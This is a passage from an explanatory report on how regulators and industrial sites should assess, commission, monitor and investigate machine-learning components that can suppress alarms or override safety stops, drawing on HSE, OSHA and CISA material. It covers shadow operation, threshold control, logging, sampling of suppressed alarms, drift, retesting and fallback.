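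This approach avoids the EU's problem, where a safety duty depends on one undefined phrase. But it doesn't guarantee that anyone outside the company checks the model before people rely on it, and the employer may not learn that the evidence was inadequate until after an accident.

Britain's 2008 regulations on the sale of machines implement the old EU directive, according to *Machinery safety legislation*, a UK government call for evidence updated in February 2026. Manufacturers who meet specific requirements of that directive may continue to sell machines with the EU's CE marking in Great Britain. In Northern Ireland, the new EU regulation applies under the Windsor Framework. Some respondents to the call for evidence supported compulsory third-party assessment for high-risk products, while others warned about cost and a shortage of assessors.

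### The United States

US workplace law mainly regulates employers, and federal law does not generally require industrial machines to be approved before sale. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has rules on guarding machines and isolating them from power during repairs, but no specific standard for robots or machine learning. Where no specific rule applies, OSHA can use the *general duty clause* of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. The clause requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm.

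To enforce the clause, OSHA must show that the hazard was recognised and that there was a feasible way to reduce it. Voluntary industry standards, known as consensus standards, can help establish both. The main one for robots is ANSI/A3 R15.06, whose 2025 edition adopts the international ISO 10218 standard. An employer who let a classifier override a stop without meeting that standard's requirements for safety functions would be in a weak position, even though the standard is not law. But OSHA may find it harder to show that the industry recognised the hazard when the error is specific to a trained model, such as failing to detect people in new overalls.

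Chemical plants with large quantities of hazardous substances have stricter duties. They must document that their equipment follows generally accepted good engineering practice, for which IEC 61511 is a common benchmark. They must also review changes before making them, and adding an alarm filter could count as one. For forklifts, OSHA requires the truck maker's written approval before any modification that affects safe operation, so a warehouse would normally need it before fitting an AI braking system.

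OSHA has required third-party assessment in at least one narrow case. In 1988 it allowed mechanical presses to start automatically when a light curtain detected that the operator's hands were clear, but only if an outside organisation validated the system. By OSHA's review in 2004, no organisation had taken on that role, so employers could not use the technique. The EU's rule for self-evolving components likewise depends on there being enough notified bodies that can judge a trained model.

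## What must a site do once the equipment is running?

Where the law requires outside assessors, they check a learned gate before anyone relies on it. The site must then keep the gate and its surroundings close to the state the assessors checked.

### What British firms report

*Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) collected 247 examples of AI use from 14 industries that HSE regulates. HSE staff entered cases they knew about, and 150 of the examples came from an anonymous survey advertised mainly on LinkedIn from August to November 2024. The researchers discarded another 47 entries as duplicates, wish lists or otherwise invalid.

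About a quarter of the cases use AI to write safety documents. In another 21%, AI controls vehicles, robots or process plant, and a few of these systems resemble learned gates. One adds protection by stopping a refuse lorry's bin lift when a worker is in the danger zone, while another adjusts fill-level limits in process plant, which could remove protection. Its one-line description leaves out whether a fixed limit backs up the model.

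The most cases came from logistics and transport, construction, and manufacturing. Firms use mobile robots and forklifts to stack and collect goods in automated warehouses. The logistics evidence is less useful for warehouses than it looks because some of it concerns systems that monitor lorry drivers for fatigue.

Firms reported human approval for high-risk decisions, separate safety systems without AI, continuous checks on the model's output, regular audits and automatic shutdown. *How is AI used in the Health and Safety Executive's regulated sectors*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, adds controlled trials and zones that people may not enter. These controls are sensible, but Chambers and colleagues do not count how many firms used each one and had to rely on the firms' own descriptions. Some of the reviews that firms reported as independent were done by another part of the same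 company. The respondents also volunteered, so the researchers do not treat them as a representative sample.

Respondents did not know what type of AI they had in 23.5% of the computer-vision cases. This figure comes from only a handful of answers, but staff who do not know that a camera contains a trained model have no reason to retest it when the lighting changes.

### Commissioning in shadow mode

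The first task is therefore an inventory. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* recommends listing every AI component and everything that depends on it. *Operational technology* means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published the guidance in December 2025 with eight other agencies, from seven countries in all.

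CISA advises sites to test a model on dedicated test equipment, then on realistic hardware outside production, and only then on the live plant. On the live plant, a learned gate should start in shadow operation, with its output disconnected ("What evidence can show that the error rate is low enough?" covers how many demands this takes). The site should decide in advance what will end the shadow period. For the reactor's alarm filter, the site might require the period to include a start-up, a shutdown and several months at each production level, and require an engineer to judge every real alarm that the filter would have hidden.

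Shadow operation also gives the site a baseline. Engineers can record how often the model would suppress an alarm and what scores it usually gives, then compare later months with those figures.

The site can then extend the gate's authority in steps, each of which needs its own approval. The filter might first grey out nuisance alarms, then hide those from a few noisy instruments, and later hide others.

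### Who may change the threshold

In the robot cell, someone can lower the classifier's threshold in a few seconds. A supervisor who has had ten needless stops in one night has an obvious reason to do so, even though the classifier will then miss more people.

The site should treat the threshold like the trip setting of an interlock. Production staff may request a change, but someone responsible for safety approves it after a test at the new value. A temporary change should expire automatically, so nobody has to remember to reverse it.

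Sites should place similar restrictions on suppliers. CISA advises sites to negotiate contracts that let the operator decide when AI features are on and require the supplier to report any sign that its AI can give bad advice or act inappropriately. For a learned gate, the contract should also forbid remote updates without the site's consent.

### Logging every suppression and override

Whenever the gate withholds protection, the site needs to record the time, the duration, the threshold, and the model's version, input and output. Staff overrides should go in the same log, with the person's name and reason. CISA recommends giving the AI an identity in the log that is distinct from any user or machine. An engineer can then see whether the filter hid an alarm or an operator shelved it.

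The alarm system must still generate the alarms that the filter hides. If a setting stops the system from generating an alarm, as "suppression by design" does in WinCC OA, reviewers have nothing to examine.

A pallet classifier's log also needs images. If a site handles 200 pallets a shift and saves ten images a second for ten seconds around each one, it will store 20,000 images a shift, or about 2 gigabytes at 100 kilobytes each. Storage is cheap, but workers appear in the images, and respondents in the HSE study named data-protection law as an obstacle to monitoring. The site and its staff should agree on who may view the images and when the site will delete them.

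A torque policy changes its limit continuously, so the site has to keep a continuous log, which should include the limits, the arm's movements and the measured forces.

### Sampling what the filter hid

Suppose a large site's filter hides 8,000 alarms a month, and 40 of them should have reached an operator. Each month, engineers draw 400 hidden alarms at random and judge from what the process did next whether each should have been hidden. They expect to find about two wrong suppressions and agree to investigate if they find six or more. If the filter has not changed, chance alone triggers an investigation about once in five years.

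Now suppose wrong suppressions triple to 120 a month. The expected number in the sample rises to six:

| Months since the rise | Chance that the sample has triggered an investigation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 56% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 91% |

This works because the site has many real alarms. The reactor plant described earlier has only ten a year. Its filter hides roughly 790 alarms a month, but hides a real one only once every two years. If *s* jumped from 5% to 50%, the filter would hide five real alarms a year. Engineers who reviewed 100 hidden alarms a month would take 19 months on average to find a real one, and by then the filter would have hidden about eight.

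Reviewing all 790 takes about 26 hours a month, at two minutes each, and shortens the average wait to between two and three months. Even then, the engineers would need many years to detect a smaller deterioration, such as a rise in *s* from 5% to 10%, because it adds only one hidden real alarm every two years.

Engineers can use their time better by first reviewing suppressed alarms that came shortly before an interlock trip, another alarm on the same equipment or an operator's intervention. They should also review a small random sample of suppressed alarms, because some real faults aren't followed by any of these events.

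Staging demands on the classifier reveals a higher miss rate even sooner. Only about four people a month walk through the gap in the robot cell. If the classifier's miss rate has risen to 10%, technicians who move a dummy through the gap 20 times a month, with the robot's drives off, have an 88% chance of seeing at least one miss that month. They must pose the dummy kneeling and bending as well as standing, and dress it in the site's current overalls.

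### Tracking drift

The site can watch for warning signs without anyone having to identify an error. It can track image brightness, disagreement between sensors, the model's scores and the share of alarms it suppresses, and investigate any lasting departure from the baseline.

A steady suppression rate is weak evidence that an alarm filter is working properly. Real alarms are so rare that if the reactor's filter began to suppress all of them, its overall suppression rate would rise by less than 0.1 percentage points.

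*A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025) adapts conventional hazard studies to a self-driving factory vehicle. In these studies, engineers go through a system using guide words such as "more" and "less" and ask what each deviation could cause. Chambers, who also led the HSE survey, adds "drift", "misinterpretation" and "overconfidence". He recommends continuous drift detection and set triggers for retraining. He concludes that reassessment at fixed intervals, or after a trigger, can miss some risks that change over time. For example, if low sun blinded a camera for twenty minutes on clear winter mornings, quarterly afternoon tests would never reveal it.

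### Retesting after a change

Some changes make old test results irrelevant. The gate should return to shadow mode until the site has repeated the tests that the change affects:

| Change | Possible problem | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| New product or packaging | Workers are harder to distinguish from dark wrapping | Staged crossings beside the new load |
| New layout | A window behind the conveyor causes glare | Crossings in the worst light, and the stopping distance |
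| New sensor | The replacement reads slightly high | Comparison with a second instrument, then staged demands |
| New robot tool | Contact happens at a different point | Contact forces at several places along the arm |
| Retrained model | New errors can appear anywhere | All tests, plus a new shadow period |

Most plants already review physical modifications, but changes that nobody thinks of as technical are easier to miss. For example, whoever orders new overalls won't think of the classifier unless the site lists workwear among the model's test conditions.

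A learned gate should be retrained only for a stated reason, and the result should be treated as a new model. Frequent retraining can teach a detector that a slow fault is normal, and it replaces each version before the site can collect enough evidence about it. CISA recommends continuously refining models with new data, after validation in simulation. That may suit a model that predicts maintenance needs, but it is poor advice for a learned gate.

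### When the model is out of service

If the model crashes, loses a sensor or operates outside its tested conditions, its permission to suppress alarms must lapse automatically. One way is to require the filter to renew that permission every few seconds and have the alarm system display every alarm if the renewals stop. In the robot cell, the light curtain then stops the robot as usual and the drive uses its lowest verified torque limit. CISA advises sites to set performance thresholds for returning to non-AI systems and to include AI failures in their functional-safety and emergency procedures.

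Restoring full protection can make the work harder. The reactor's operators are used to one or two alarms a day, but without the filter they get about 27. In the robot cell, every pallet that reaches the curtain stops the robot, so staff may want to bypass the curtain until someone repairs the classifier. The site therefore needs a workable fallback, such as conventional muting, a slower production rate or an extra operator.

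### How staff come to rely on the gate

When a filter is right thousands of times in a row, operators come to treat a quiet display as a sign that the plant is healthy. They check trends less often and get less practice at picking the urgent alarm out of a long list, and new staff may never learn how. The filter may fail during a process upset, when operators most need that skill.

Most of the available evidence is opinion. Respondents in the HSE study named over-reliance and loss of skill among the risks. AI Spectrum India's *National Safety Council and Wolters Kluwer Enablon report finds adoption of AI* reports that 65% of 1,053 US safety, operations and risk professionals surveyed in 2026 called over-reliance a key risk of AI. Neither survey measured anyone's performance. Lloyd's Register Foundation (2025) drew on 91 studies of new workplace technologies, along with expert interviews and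 a workshop. According to HSM's *Report explores emerging tech impact on safety*, it found that wearable safety devices may make workers complacent, depending on how firms use them, and that collaborative robots need more research.

In the Uber crash, a more concrete example of reliance, the human operator was looking down instead of watching the road. This is a single case, and it shows lost attention rather than lost skill.

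According to The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, only 15% of respondents to a SANS Institute survey said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. This suggests that few sites should count on manual operation as a long-term fallback. It does not show that AI eroded anyone's skills, because staff shortages could explain much of the result.

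Practice may not be enough if operators cannot see what the model is doing. Wheatley (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Abnormal Situation Management*, argues that as AI spreads through a plant's controls, supervisors will find it harder to distinguish process changes from the AI's interventions.

Reliance can also invalidate a risk calculation. In Chambers' example, drift puts the factory vehicle on course for a collision once in ten years, and four protections can prevent it. An anomaly detector, an operator's remote override and a hard-wired stop button each fail one time in ten, and a separate lidar system fails one time in 100. If all four fail independently, a collision happens once in a million years, and the target is once in 100,000 years.

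Chambers warns that the anomaly detector may fail together with the vehicle's main model if both were trained on similar data. Without the detector, the vehicle only just meets the target. The stop button is independent of the software, but, like the remote override, it works only if a person notices the danger. If the detector fails with the main model, and an operator who misses the chance to use one of these controls always misses the chance to use the other, collisions happen once in 10,000 years, ten times the permitted rate.

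Regular drills can preserve some of the skill. The reactor plant could switch the filter off for one shift in 90, with an extra operator present, and record how many real or simulated alarms the crew misses, so that it has its own measurements. The plant would lose about 1% of the filter's benefit. CISA also suggests training staff to check a model's output against other sensors and their own senses.

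HSE's ThinkSHARP project is studying how handing mental work to AI affects people in major-hazard industries. A survey for the project, announced in HSE's *Health and safety updates* (2026), closed in April.

The UK AI Security Institute has also supported HSE research on AI in process safety. The institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists a grant to HSE's scientists and the company Emlyn Square for a project on high-hazard environments, which is probably the same work. HSE says the research is done but gives no findings, and its publications list (HSE, 2026), updated in July, contains no report from it. During 2026/27, HSE plans to publish new guidance on how safety law applies to AI.

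### What an investigator needs after an accident

The NTSB could reconstruct how the Uber car's software classified the woman at each moment because the car had recorded it. For a learned gate, investigators need at least:

- the exact model, software and threshold in use, with a history of who changed them
- the raw sensor data from before, during and after the accident, with synchronised clocks
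- the model's outputs, and the commands that reached the alarm display, stop circuit or drive
- what the operator's screen displayed, and what the operator did
- earlier wrong suppressions, drift warnings, overrides and retests
- records of staff training and of drills without the model

Investigators can rerun the decision if they have a frozen model and the original data. They can then change one input at a time, for example by correcting a faulty temperature reading, to find out whether the alarm would have appeared. They cannot do this if the supplier has overwritten the old version, so the site should keep a copy of every version it has used.

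The log should also record what the protection would have done without the model. If a machine fails to stop for a person, the log will then show whether the light curtain missed the person or the classifier cancelled the stop.

The site should lock these records after any serious event, before they are automatically deleted. Separate laws determine which decisions a manufacturer must record and which accidents an employer must report. According to a British government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Technology*, the duty to report an accident applies however the employer identified or recorded it. That duty may not apply when the system wrongly suppresses an alarm but nobody is hurt, so the site needs its own rule for investigating near misses.

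### The December 2025 guidance on safety decisions

CISA and its partner agencies warn that AI can invent plausible but false information, and they say that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They also warn that AI in general may not be reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions independently. This broader warning covers a pallet classifier, although a supplier might argue that the advice on safety decisions does not, because the classifier does not generate text. Giving a gate sole authority over a stop command is hard to reconcile with the broader warning.

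The guidance makes humans responsible for functional safety and recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. How a person can be involved depends on the time available. An operator may have ten minutes to approve a longer suppression of a pressure alarm, but there is no time to approve each decision about a light curtain when the robot needs to start braking immediately. In the second case, people have to approve the conditions and limits in advance and review the log afterwards. Fixed protections have to prevent the first accident, because the review comes too late to do so.

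The agencies name bypassed safety processes and model drift as significant risks. Their main concern is that someone could manipulate an AI system's data, model or software to get around safety measures. They give no separate advice for plants that deliberately authorise a model to suspend a protection, as many learned gates are designed to do. The guidance is voluntary and written for critical infrastructure, so a warehouse operator might never read it.

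*NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports that US agencies described attacks on industrial controllers as an "active threat" in August. To guard against tampering, sites should restrict who can alter sensors and models, check that the installed model is the approved version, and keep the interlocks separate. CISA prefers designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI lasting access to it. A model that only looks for nuisance alarms can work this way. A filter that hides alarms has to send decisions back into the control system, so the site has to protect that connection as part of the safety function.
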